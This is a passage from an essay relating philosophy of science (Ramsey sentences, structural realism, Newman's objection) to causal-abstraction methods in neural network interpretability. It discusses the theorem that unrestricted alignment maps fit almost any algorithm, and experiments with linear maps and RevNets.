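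The definition of a constructive abstraction has the same logical form as the circuit's Ramsey sentence, since it requires that some suitable grouping of low-level variables exist. Abstraction under translation adds another existential quantifier, over the translation map. But a researcher who has run DAS can print the rotation matrix and list the coordinates, not just assert that a rotation exists, much as the detective's audience could point to Plum.

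To reduce one theory to another, Lewis needs the premises that certain things already named in the other theory realise the first theory and that nothing else does. Together, these premises imply identities, such as that B2 is this block of coordinates. A successful search supports the first premise but not the second, since another block might score just as well. So the researcher can say that this block fills B2's role, but she needs a further argument to say that it is B2.

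With a score of 98 per cent, the block doesn't strictly realise the theory. Lewis allows for near misses by replacing the theory with a slightly weaker one that the near miss does satisfy, for example that the outputs agree in at least 98 per cent of interchanges. But the weaker theory is more likely to have several realisations, which would make it harder to call any one of them the match.

### Knowing only structure

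Many philosophers who use Ramsey sentences hold that we can't do what the researcher with a printed matrix does. Epistemic structural realism is the view that science can tell us how the unobservable world is structured, but not what its occupants are like in themselves. (Lewis himself later argued that we never learn what occupies the most basic roles.)

Bertrand Russell held a version of this view in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He thought we know the qualities of our perceptions directly and can only infer their causes. If two notes sound different, two different physical stimuli have reached the ear, so the stimuli for a scale of notes must form a series, but we can't tell in what respect they differ.

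John Worrall gave a new reason for the view in 1989. When physicists replaced Fresnel's theory of light as vibrations in an ether with Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic fields, they gave up his account of what vibrates but kept the structure of the vibrations. If structure survives such changes, it may be the part of a theory that we should believe. Worrall and Elie Zahar later proposed that a theory's Ramsey sentence expresses this part.

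Here, two collections, each with a relation among its members, have the same structure if we can pair off their members one to one so that two members of the first stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the other. For example, we can draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone.

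### Newman's objection

The acquaintance example comes from the mathematician Max Newman, who found Russell's division of knowledge attractive but thought it left almost nothing to know. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), he argued roughly as follows.

1. If we know only the structure of the unobserved world, then all we know about it is that some relation among its members has a certain structure, W.
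2. Any set of pairs counts as a relation.
3. If a collection has the right number of members, some set of pairs of those members has structure W, whatever W is.
4. So all we know about the unobserved world is how many members it has.

Suppose three sealed boxes contain one object each, and call the objects a, b and c. A physicist announces that some relation puts them in order. This is true whatever the objects are, because the set of pairs (a, b), (b, c), (a, c) is such a relation. There are nine ordered pairs, counting each object with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 sets of pairs. Six of these are orderings and two are loops, such as (a, b), (b, c), (c, a), so it would be equally true to say that some relation arranges the objects in a loop. Either claim would be false only if there were fewer than three objects. If the physicist had said that a is heavier than b and b is heavier than c,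 she would have specified the relation, and she could have been wrong even with three objects.

Newman argues that his objection still holds if we distinguish real relations from mere lists of pairs. He accepts the distinction, and calls a relation fictitious if all we can say about it is which objects it holds between. But once the objects have names, there are relations that hold between the same objects and aren't fictitious. For example, "has a name earlier in the alphabet than" puts a, b and c in order.

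Russell could require an important relation, and dismiss alphabetical order as trivial, only if we could know something about relations besides which things they relate. His view rules out that knowledge for unperceived events. Carnap met the same difficulty in a 1928 book and proposed to treat the difference between arbitrary lists and "founded" relations (roughly, natural ones that we could experience) as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, find it absurd to count this as logic, and it is hard to disagree.

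Russell conceded a good deal in a letter to Newman. He was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed the point, and said he had always assumed that unperceived events could adjoin perceived ones in space and time. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the printed letter, so its exact wording may be unreliable.

Newman wrote about the physical world, but his reasoning applies to any hidden system. Hilary Putnam later used a very similar argument against some realist views of truth and reference. Philosophers have also used related arguments to argue that almost any object computes almost anything.

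Without the interventions, the circuit's Ramsey sentence reduces to the claim that there are quantities x1 and x2 such that, on each of the sixteen inputs, x1 = same(A1, A2), x2 = same(A3, A4) and C = same(x1, x2). If any assignment of values to inputs counts as a quantity, this is true of everything that gives the right answers, because we can write down the values of x1 and x2 in a table ourselves. It is true of the crosswise circuit, a lookup table, and a child who has memorised the sixteen answers.

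We could require x1 and x2 to be functions of the network's state at some layer. The layer must then have at least four possible states, which is the kind of fact about how many things there are that Newman allowed. It must also be in different states on inputs that differ in x1 or x2. A sufficiently flexible probe could establish this without showing that the network uses either quantity.

### Ramsey sentences that make predictions

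Newman's argument is strongest against a theory with no observational content. Most Ramsey sentences are less vulnerable because they keep the old terms. According to Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Newman's paper went almost unnoticed until 1985, when Demopoulos and Friedman extended the objection to Ramsey sentences that keep these terms. They argued that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, mathematics guarantees that its Ramsey sentence is true, provided the world contains the right number of things.

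Suppose each of the three boxes has a lamp on it. According to a theory, each hidden object has a different amount of a quantity called zest, and the more zest an object has, the brighter the lamp on its box. The theory's Ramsey sentence is the claim that some quantity fits this description. If the lamps all differ in brightness, we can construct such a quantity by assigning 3 to the object under the brightest lamp, 2 to the next and 1 to the last. Someone who thinks that a timer controls the lamps and that the objects have no effect on them can therefore accept the Ramsey sentence.

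Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, made the claim precise and corrected it. A model of a theory is a collection of things and relations that makes the theory true. Ketland proves that a Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model whose observable part exactly matches the observable part of the world and which contains as many unobservable things as the world does. The proof generalizes the zest construction. It pairs the unobservable things in the model with those in the world, then uses the pairing to copy the model's relations onto the things in the world.

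This differs from the earlier version because a theory can have only true observational consequences and still have no such model. Ketland (2013), in *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?*, gives an example in which the observable things are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The theory contains every truth about them that we can state in terms of zero and "the next number", and adds a new property F. Zero has F, the successor of anything with F has F, and something lacks F. (The post omits the condition on zero, but without it nothing need have F.) The theory is consistent, since it would be true if there were further numbers beyond all the ordinary ones, and so it has no false consequences about the ordinary numbers. But no set of ordinary numbers fits the description of F, so the Ramsey sentence is false. Ketland suspects that any real case of this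 kind would depend on whether there are infinitely many observable things, and a circuit with sixteen inputs is not such a case.

In *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), Ketland applies his theorem to structural realism. Constructive empiricists hold that we should believe only a theory's claims about observable things. If Ketland's theorem is right, a structural realist who relies on Ramsey sentences adds only a belief about how many things there are. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, maintains that a Ramsey sentence has as much physical content as the original theory. It has some, because two lamps of equal brightness would refute the Ramsey sentence about zest. But it's hard to see how that sentence can have as much content as the original theory, since someone who believes in the timer also accepts it.

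*Ramsey equivalence* (Dewar 2017) illustrates an exception with an invented theory of colour. In this theory, all and only red things consist of scarlatineal particles, all and only blue things consist of azurean particles, and nothing is both red and blue. Which things are red and which are blue therefore determines which things consist of each kind of particle, so removing the particles' names loses nothing. The version of the circuit's theory without interventions is similar. The inputs fix the values of x1 and x2, so the Ramsey sentence loses no distinctions, but x1 is then only another description of A1 and A2.

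### Restricting the relations

The most direct reply to Newman is to deny that every set of pairs is a relation of the relevant kind. Many philosophers think that some properties and relations are natural, meaning that things that share them really resemble each other. Having the same charge is a plausible example, while being either a coin or on the Moon is not. If the physicist says that some natural relation orders the three hidden objects, she could be wrong, so the restriction gives her claim content.

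It is much less clear that a structural realist can use it. Stathis Psillos argues, in a passage that Dewar quotes, that we can't pick out the important relations without saying what they are, which goes beyond structure. Demopoulos and Friedman add that we can't define them as the relations that appear in laws of nature, since those are the relations we were trying to identify. Newman demanded evidence that some structures have no relation of the favoured kind behind them, because otherwise the claim that one exists is still empty.

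Dewar argues that the restriction fails even if structural realists are entitled to it. If Ramsey sentences express structure, two theories should have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences are logically equivalent. When the variables range over all relations, this standard makes far too many theories equivalent, because it ignores everything except observable facts and the number of objects. Too few theories are equivalent if the variables range over an arbitrary selection of relations. For instance, one theory may describe time with "earlier than" and another with "no later than". Each can define the other's term, but a selection could include one relation and leave out the other. Selections that include everything definable from their members avoid this problem, but Dewar thinks they risk including all relations again, and that the standard they give is too loose anyway.

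Requiring features to be natural in the philosophers' sense would be too strict for a neural network. Charge in a memory chip may qualify, but a rotated block of activations in the eighth layer surely doesn't, and neither do most neurons. Researchers need a weaker restriction, which they impose by choosing a class of alignment maps. They usually prefer linear maps because later layers can easily read out linearly encoded information, a reason based on how the network computes. Researchers can inspect every weight, so they know more about the network than its abstract structure. Russell had no comparable information about the unperceived world.

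### Requiring causes or laws

We might instead require the theory to say that the hidden quantity, zest, makes the lamps bright, or that the lamps match it as a matter of physical law. In *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, Melia and Saatsi (2006) consider several ways to restrict the variables, such as to natural, intrinsic or causal properties, but they prefer to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the theory.

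This addition seems too weak by itself. We could define each object's zest as the brightness of the lamp on its box. Then objects with more zest necessarily have brighter lamps, and the believer in the timer can agree again. To exclude this quantity, we have to require that zest belong to the object and not to its lamp, which restricts the variables after all.

We can exclude the lamp's brightness more naturally by appealing to interventions. Suppose we require that someone could change an object's zest without directly touching the lamp, and that the lamp would then change. The lamp's brightness doesn't meet this requirement, because no one can change it without changing the lamp. Someone who believes in the timer can now deny the claim about zest. Newman would point out that this requirement relies on an understanding of causation that isn't itself structural. He concluded that Russell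 needed a direct grasp of what it is for two unperceived events to be causally adjoined, and doubted that Russell could easily account for it. An interpretability researcher has less to explain, because she overwrites activations herself.

But a causal requirement doesn't settle which quantities can meet it. Take the crosswise circuit, in which E1 = same(A1, A3), E2 = same(A2, A4) and C = same(E1, E2). Define

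F1 = same(E1, same(A2, A3))

F2 = same(E2, same(A2, A3)).

In ordinary runs, F1 always equals same(A1, A2), F2 always equals same(A3, A4), and C equals same(F1, F2). To set F2 to 1, the engineer replaces E2's function with same(A2, A3). On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, this changes E2 from 1 to 0 and C from 0 to 1. C then stays at 1 if she flips A3, but becomes 0 if she flips A2 instead. Setting B2 to 1 in the neighbour circuit gave the same results. So if F1 and F2 count as internal variables, the crosswise circuit satisfies the neighbour circuit's Ramsey sentence, including the parts about interventions.

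One reason not to count them is that setting F2 in this way makes E2 depend on A3, although no wire in the crosswise circuit runs from A3 to E2. The engineer has therefore supplied part of the comparison herself. This seems a good reason to readers who think in terms of circuit diagrams, but it relies on facts about wiring, which the Ramsey sentence doesn't include unless someone adds them.

### Keeping more of the vocabulary

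That suggests removing fewer terms. Russell's version of the view kept only words for what we perceive. Melia and Saatsi point out that many predicates, such as "has mass", apply to both observable and unobservable things, and that a structural realist who understands them need not replace them with variables. If the physicist says that some relation orders the hidden objects and always runs from heavier to lighter, her claim is false when two of them weigh the same.

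Lewis had relied on the same point in replying to John Winnie, who proved in 1967 that theories always have more than one realisation. Winnie's proof lets the meaning of a term such as "bigger than" vary when it applies to theoretical entities. Lewis replied that we understood such terms before the theory, and that they mean the same when we apply them to things too small to see. Ketland's theorem, by contrast, concerns Ramsey sentences that replace the terms relating observable things to unobservable ones.

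Keeping terms helps only to a limited extent, because the theorem still applies to the terms we remove. As Dewar notes, the new Ramsey sentence is true if the theory fits all the facts that we can state in the terms we kept. Unless those terms also fix everything that the removed terms described, the Ramsey sentence cannot distinguish situations that differ only in the removed terms. In the example of the boxes, all the additional content comes from "heavier". *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument* (Smithson 2017) reports a common complaint that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of structural realism. The complaint has some force against this reply, because the more terms we keep, the less our knowledge is of structure alone.

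Interpretability researchers can accept that consequence, since few of them set out to defend structural realism. They understood "neuron", "layer", "weight" and "copy from another run" before anyone proposed that a network contains B2. Because those terms already have meanings, the claim that something in the network plays B2's role can be false. In the network that Geiger and his co-workers trained on pairs of objects, for example, the claim was false when "something" meant a group of neurons but true, as far as the tests showed, when it meant a block of rotated coordinates.

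## Why unrestricted maps make every algorithm fit

So far we have looked for B2 in groups of neurons or blocks of rotated coordinates, but the general theory doesn't limit alignment maps to rotations. If we allow every invertible function as an alignment map, the test excludes very few algorithms. Philosophers of mind met the same difficulty when they tried to say what it takes for a physical object to compute something.

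### Rocks and walls

On early accounts of computation, a physical system implements a computation whenever we can map its states to the computation's states so that the two sequences match. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any object would then implement almost any computation. In 1992 John Searle gave the example of the wall behind him, which would count as running a word processor because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the right structure.

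A rock warms in the sun from 10 to 11 to 12 degrees. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the four-input circuit goes through three stages: it receives the inputs, computes B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, and outputs C = 0. If we pair the three temperatures with these stages, the rock goes through them in the right order. We could also pair the temperatures with the stages of the crosswise circuit, and the same warming would then be a run of that circuit.

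The labels cover only one run, so they don't determine what the rock would have done on the input 1, 1, 1, 1. And since a single temperature stands for both B1 and B2, nobody could change B2 without changing B1. David Chalmers replied in 1996 with an account that addresses both problems. He described computations as machines whose overall state has several components. A system implements such a machine only if it has a separate part for each component and the causal relations among the parts match the machine's rules, including the rules for states it never enters. The rock has no such parts, so it doesn't implement the machine.

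Geiger, Harding and Icard offer causal abstraction as a precise version of this idea. It requires separate variables and matching effects when corresponding interventions are made on the network and the algorithm. For neural networks, these requirements do not block Putnam's and Searle's arguments, although many philosophers had presumed that requirements of this kind would.

### The theorem

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an algorithm for a task is an abstraction of a network under some alignment map if five conditions hold.

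1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could in principle number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of sentences, and of digital images of a fixed size.
2. No layer merges two inputs. Each input produces its own pattern of activations in every layer. (Mathematicians call this injectivity.)
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network produce it, without a tie.
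4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in an order that fits the algorithm's order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The alignment map can be any invertible function that redescribes one layer at a time, provided it leaves the inputs unchanged and the network's output counts as the algorithm's output. Some such map makes the network and the algorithm agree on every interchange intervention, including those that copy a value from a run that already contained an interchange.

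The paper's abstract describes mapping any network to any algorithm, which is broader than what the theorem establishes. The theorem requires that the network solve the task and that the algorithm be one for that task, so the two must already give the same answers on ordinary runs. It can't be used, for example, to find a chess program in a network that compares shapes. For a network that solves the four-input task and meets the other conditions, the theorem gives separate alignments with the neighbour circuit, the crosswise circuit, and an algorithm that counts the ones.

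### How the proof works

Suppose a network solves the four-input task and has a hidden layer of three neurons whose activations are different for each input. We can number the sixteen inputs by reading them as binary numerals, so 1, 1, 0, 1 is 13 and 1, 0, 0, 1 is 9. We can then build a map that fits the neighbour circuit to this layer in five steps.

1. Send the activations that input 13 produces to the point (13, 13, 13), those that input 9 produces to (9, 9, 9), and so on. This is possible because no two inputs share their activations.
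2. Assign the first coordinate to B1 and the second to B2, and leave the third spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can work out B1 from the first and B2 from the second.
3. Consider an interchange. Copying B2 from the run on input 9 into the run on input 13 gives the point (13, 9, 13). No input produces this point, so we are still free to decide which activations belong to it.
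4. Work out what the algorithm predicts. In input 13 the first pair match, so B1 is 1. In input 9 the second pair differ, so B2 is 0. C should therefore be 0. Pick some activations from which the rest of the network outputs a no, and pair them with (13, 9, 13).
5. Do the same for the other mixed points, of which there are 4,080 in all, with different activations each time. Then extend the map to all remaining activations.

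When a researcher now makes this interchange and converts the result back into neuron activations, those activations make the network output "no", as the neighbour circuit predicts.

To fit the crosswise circuit instead, she changes only the choices in steps 4 and 5. Input 13 gives E1 = same(1, 0) = 0 and input 9 gives E2 = same(0, 1) = 0. The two values match, so C should be 1, and she pairs (13, 9, 13) with activations that produce a yes. The network's weights haven't changed, but it now passes every interchange test for the crosswise circuit.

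The full proof has to cover infinitely many inputs. If one setting of a layer produces a given output without a tie, then so do all settings close enough to it, and there are uncountably many of these. There are only countably many mixed points, so there are always enough settings. When an algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof goes through the layers in order and uses the spare neurons to carry forward the results of earlier layers.

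In step 4 the researcher runs the algorithm herself and stores the result in the map. The network contributes only distinct states for distinct inputs, correct answers when nobody intervenes, and some way of producing each answer. Almost all the structure comes from the person describing the system, much as in Newman's objection. Sutter and colleagues themselves call the map a form of extreme overfitting.

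### A layer that merges inputs

The hand-built network, by contrast, gives some different inputs the same activations, which rules out some algorithms. Neither paper works through this case, but an example shows it. Each of the four first-layer neurons computes a difference within a pair, so all four are 0 on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The crosswise variable E1 = same(A1, A3) is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, so no map of that layer, however complicated, can recover it. Later layers compute only from the first layer's output, so no map of them can recover E1 either.

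| Stage | Distinct patterns across the sixteen inputs |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 16 |
| First layer | 9 |
| Second layer | 4 |
| Output | 2 |

The failure also appears when a researcher looks only at outputs. Copying E1 from 0, 0, 0, 0 into some base run must affect the network exactly as copying it from 0, 0, 1, 1 does, but the crosswise circuit predicts opposite answers. We can even put a ceiling on the score. If she draws bases and sources at random from the sixteen inputs, the first layer's activations settle the crosswise circuit's prediction only when both pairs differ in the base and both pairs differ in the source. That happens in 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of draws. In the rest, a yes and a no are equally likely given the activations, so no map can do better than chance. The highest possible interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

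1/16 + (15/16 × 1/2) = 17/32,

or about 53 per cent.

The same two inputs also rule out the algorithm that pairs the outer inputs together and the inner inputs together, and the algorithm that counts the 1s. They don't rule out the circuit M*, in which D1 records whether the first pair matches and D2 holds the whole answer, because the first layer preserves everything that D1 and D2 depend on. When a layer discards information, an unrestricted map can't fit the algorithms that need that information, but it can still fit all the others.

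This result depends on redescribing one layer at a time. A translation that combined hidden variables with inputs would bring E1 back, since in the neighbour circuit

E1 = same(B1, same(A2, A3)).

Setting E1 would then mean giving B1 a new function of A2 and A3. The general definition that Geiger, Harding and Icard use permits this if the class of translations is wide enough.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights gives different inputs different activations in every layer with probability 1. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small network trained on the pairs task, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations. But training had pushed some of them very close together. In the last hidden layer, the closest two inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 45 times closer together than the closest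 two that did not. Among the raw inputs, the ratio was about two. So the network had almost discarded the differences that the task did not require. The theorem counts even the smallest difference as preserved, but we learn little about what later layers respond to from a map that relies on a difference of a few ten-thousandths.

### Training the maps

Even if a map provably exists, there may be no practical way to find it, so Sutter's team trained three kinds of maps. The simplest picked out single neurons, and the next were orthogonal matrices, as in DAS. The most flexible were reversible networks (RevNets), neural networks whose input can be computed exactly from their output. A RevNet with more or wider layers is more flexible.

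They began with the pairs task, using objects made of four numbers each and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. The trained network was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They trained each map on 1.28 million interchanges and tested it on 10,000 others. With linear maps, the score for the neighbour algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With RevNets, it was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher using only linear maps would have concluded that the two comparisons are easy to find early in the network and hard to find later, but this pattern disappears with RevNets.

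The team then tried the same algorithm on an untrained network with random weights. The most flexible map reached an IIA above 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

One algorithm did not fit under any map tested. It stores the first object unchanged and computes the answer from it and the other three in a single step. Its score stayed near 50 per cent even with RevNets, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. When trained on only 1,000 interchanges, a RevNet matched more than 99 per cent of them. When trained on the full 1.28 million, it matched no more than 55 per cent, even of the interchanges it had trained on. It seems to have memorised the small set but been unable to memorise the large one. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite these experiments as evidence that such maps are strikingly hard to learn. That is true of this algorithm,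 but in most of the other experiments the RevNets learned maps that also worked on interchanges they had not seen.

The second set of experiments tested language models on a task called indirect object identification. The prompt introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learn the task.

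With RevNets, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size. It also aligned, though less well, with the trained versions of the two smaller models, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, since it assumes that the network solves the task. The algorithm is not an abstraction of these models, because an ordinary run counts as an intervention too, and on ordinary runs they often give the wrong name.

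The score can be perfect because almost every test copies from a different sentence, and a flexible map can be chosen to give those copies any outcome. When the variable has the same value in both sentences, copying it should change nothing. But if a model often gives the wrong name by itself and almost always gives the right one after a copy, the copy must often have changed its answer in those cases. A researcher can check this directly by comparing the output with and without the copy whenever the algorithm predicts no change.

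The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer RevNet scored almost perfectly at every step, and RevNets of one or two layers reached that level later. But linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

In the experiments so far, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When the team used different names in each set, even the RevNet could not align the untrained model of 410 million parameters with the algorithm. A RevNet still aligned the fully trained model perfectly, and a linear map aligned it reasonably well. So the RevNet had apparently relied on particular names in the untrained model, and the harder test distinguished the two models without restricting the maps to linear ones.

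It is less clear that harder tests of this kind would distinguish between two algorithms for the same task. Sutter's team also trained networks to determine whether, among three pairs of objects, the second pair matches and at least one other pair does too. One algorithm, And-Or, checks whether the second pair matches and whether either of the others does, then checks that both are true. The other, And-Or-And, checks whether the first and second pairs both match, checks whether the second and third both match, and then checks whether either result is true. The team used interchange intervention training to make one network encode And-Or-And's variables in its second layer, and another encode And-Or's.

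| Algorithm built into the network | Linear map, built-in algorithm | Linear map, rival algorithm | RevNet, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | about 100% | about 75% | nearly equal, close to perfect |
| And-Or | about 100% | about 65% | perfect |

Here the researchers knew which algorithm they had put in. The linear map recovered it, but the RevNet fitted the rival about equally well, even on held-out interchanges. Those interchanges came from the same distribution as the training set, so the result doesn't show how the two alignments would compare on new kinds of input.

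### The dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, the test rules out almost no algorithms. They could allow maps of intermediate complexity, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much more accurate a map must be to justify a given increase in complexity.

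The first half of the dilemma is more serious if non-linear variables are common. The recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied are a clear case, but others are less clear. Li and colleagues trained a language model on moves from the board game Othello and found that it encoded the state of the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues later found a linear encoding when they looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". So a failed linear search may mean that the variable is encoded non-linearly, or that the researcher is looking for the wrong variable.

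Researchers who use probes argued about the same trade-off for years. They proposed testing probes on random labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring how much a probe shortens the description of the labels. None of these became the accepted answer. Sutter and colleagues have some sympathy for linear maps, because scores under those maps follow what the model has learned, but they say they can't turn this intuition into an argument. They advise researchers to use linear maps where they have independent reason to expect linear encoding and to decide case by case otherwise. This is sensible, but that reason has to come from something other than the alignment score.

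### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion but don't think it refutes their account of implementation. They favour an interventionist view of explanation, on which explaining something means identifying what one could change to make it come out differently. Any map that passes the test gives someone this kind of control, at least in principle, by letting them change one of the algorithm's variables without changing the others. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for such control.

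They then separate whether a network implements an algorithm from whether saying so explains anything. If we cared only about one network's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs, they think we could hardly ask for more than a match between the network and the algorithm. But we usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it would do on other inputs, or after further training. In their view, an implementation is explanatory when it helps with such predictions.

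Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If she uses the neighbour algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also manage shapes paired with arrows, by treating the arrows as new values of A3 and A4. If she fails, we should conclude that the state we took for B2 registers sameness only within some narrower domain. The prediction works only if the system's own processing puts new inputs into the right states. Geiger and his co-authors doubt this will happen if the states we picked out are foreign to how the system works.

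The map from the proof is foreign in this sense. Someone who has filled in 4,000 of the 4,080 mixed points has no guidance about the other 80, and no number for an input that contains a third shape. New inputs can also provide evidence against a rival algorithm. The crosswise circuit gives wrong answers on some inputs with more than two shapes, so a network that answers those inputs correctly isn't following the circuit in general, no matter which map fitted the circuit to the network's behaviour on two shapes.

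A more expressive map would not need a list. It could work out the inputs from the activations, run the algorithm on them, and choose activations that lead to the predicted answer. This would also work on new inputs, so success on new interchanges can't by itself show that the network, rather than the map, does the computing.

A better test of a map is whether it predicts the network's mistakes. Suppose a network judges two different faces to be the same and then gives a wrong answer. If we have found the state the network uses for B2, that state should have the value for "same". The clever map would give the value for "different", because it computes B2 correctly from the inputs, so it would not predict the error.

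In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when language models would be right or wrong on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, retrieving knowledge and following instructions. One method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model realises the key causal variables on a given input. The other, value probing, uses the values of those variables to predict whether the output is correct. They scored each method by how well it ranked correct outputs above incorrect ones. Both methods scored highly on inputs like those used to develop them. On inputs from a different distribution, both did better than methods that used features chosen without regard to their causal role.

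Geiger, Harding and Icard (Icard also co-wrote the prediction paper) illustrate such a shift with the price task from the Alpaca experiments. The prices might be in Canadian dollars in one set of questions and Turkish lira in another. The currency doesn't affect the comparison, but it could easily affect a predictor that had learned something incidental about the first set.

This is good evidence that variables with the right causal role carry information about new cases that is missing from merely correlated features. It is weaker evidence about which maps to allow, because the researchers searched only with linear ones. To learn whether error prediction could replace the linear restriction as a way to choose between maps, someone would have to find variables with RevNets too and compare how well the two sets predict errors. If the RevNets' variables predicted errors just as well, there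 would be little reason to dismiss them as artefacts of the map.

The proposal also makes explanation depend on which new cases we care about. Geiger and his co-authors accept this, and expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task. That seems fine for an engineer who wants to know whether a model will handle lira. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network is really running may feel that the proposal answers a different question, but the theorem suggests that her question has no single answer without some restriction on maps.

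### Simplicity, naturalness and what counts as an intervention

Simplicity might provide such a restriction. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that people tend to propose short, general algorithms, and that humans and neural networks both seem to favour compact solutions when they learn. If so, a simple algorithm is more likely than a complicated one to describe what a network has learned.

But we can't use the algorithm's simplicity to choose between the neighbour circuit and the crosswise one, since each consists of three comparisons. When a bad alignment is complicated, the complexity is usually in the map, so we could require the algorithm and the map together to be simple. The map in the proof would do very badly by that standard, because it stores the outcome of every interchange.

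This idea is promising, but it needs a measure of simplicity, and the obvious measures can disagree. Sutter and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way on the task with three pairs. With linear maps, And-Or fitted these networks better than And-Or-And, especially in later layers, where the score for And-Or-And fell towards 50 per cent. With very small RevNets, And-Or-And fitted better. RevNets with only four hidden units matched it almost perfectly, whereas single-layer RevNets of any width never matched And-Or perfectly in the second hidden layer. A researcher who measures simplicity by linearity would therefore choose And-Or, but might choose And-Or-And if they counted the map's units instead. The team hypothesises that the networks first encoded And-Or-And's variables in a simple way and later in a non-linear one.

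Other philosophers would restrict alignments to natural parts of a system, or to states that represent something on independent grounds. Naturalness, as we have seen, is too strict for networks. The second restriction would need an account of what a state represents that does not rely on its causal role. Geiger and his co-authors add that an unrestricted map already allows manipulation and control, so either restriction would need some other justification. It seems more useful to ask how easily information can be read out, which is the usual argument for linear maps, though a later layer may be able to read some non-linear encodings too.

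The operations that the theorem relies on also may not be interventions on the algorithm's variables. In the example from the proof, copying B2 from input 9 into input 13 changes one coordinate of the new description, but in the old description it can replace the activations of all three neurons with values that we chose because they lead to the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues cite Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) for the related point that some criticisms of alignment methods depend on which definition of causality is used.

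If anything that produces the predicted output counts as "setting B2", no experiment could contradict the algorithm. A researcher therefore needs to define "setting B2" before she sees the output. DAS does not fully do this, because it uses outputs to train the map, but it comes close when she tests the finished map on new interchanges and the class of maps is narrow enough for the search to fail. The search failed with rotations on the untrained Pythia model with 410 million parameters, but with a flexible enough RevNet it failed on that model only after the team changed the names.

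## Competing and spurious features under restricted maps

Several candidate features may succeed even when we restrict the allowed maps, which is a natural response to the theorem on unrestricted maps. A candidate may also succeed even though the network never uses it.

### The case for linear maps

Researchers who restrict the map usually appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features along directions in activation space, or in subspaces spanned by a few directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence going back to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues studied word vectors and found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to the vector for "queen". Hewitt and Manning later found a linear transformation of a language model's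 activations after which the distances between words roughly match their distances in the sentence's grammatical tree.

Results of this kind mostly concern decoding. Causal evidence comes from experiments like the one on Alpaca, where copying a few rotated coordinates changed the answer roughly as the algorithm predicted.

The hypothesis does not require the directions to be perpendicular. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. If so, some of the directions can't be perpendicular to each other. A rotation keeps its axes at right angles, so it can't give each of two non-perpendicular directions its own coordinate. An invertible linear map can, which is one reason to allow this wider class of maps.

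Researchers disagree about whether pretrained language models ever need a non-linear map. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in 2025, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, see growing evidence that networks encode relevant information non-linearly. Part of the disagreement is about what "non-linear" means. Among the work they cite, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they arrange numbers along a helix. No single direction captures a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, and a researcher can copy the whole plane from one run to another after an ordinary rotation. So these findings count against the view that every feature is a single direction, but they don't show that any causal variable needs a non-linear map.

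Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets more than 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. Mueller and colleagues, who built a benchmark for interpretability methods, could not align a carry variable with the model using rotations. This variable records whether the final digits produce a carry, which people track when they add in columns. The model may encode the carry in a way that rotations miss, or it may add without one.

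### Counting explanations in small networks

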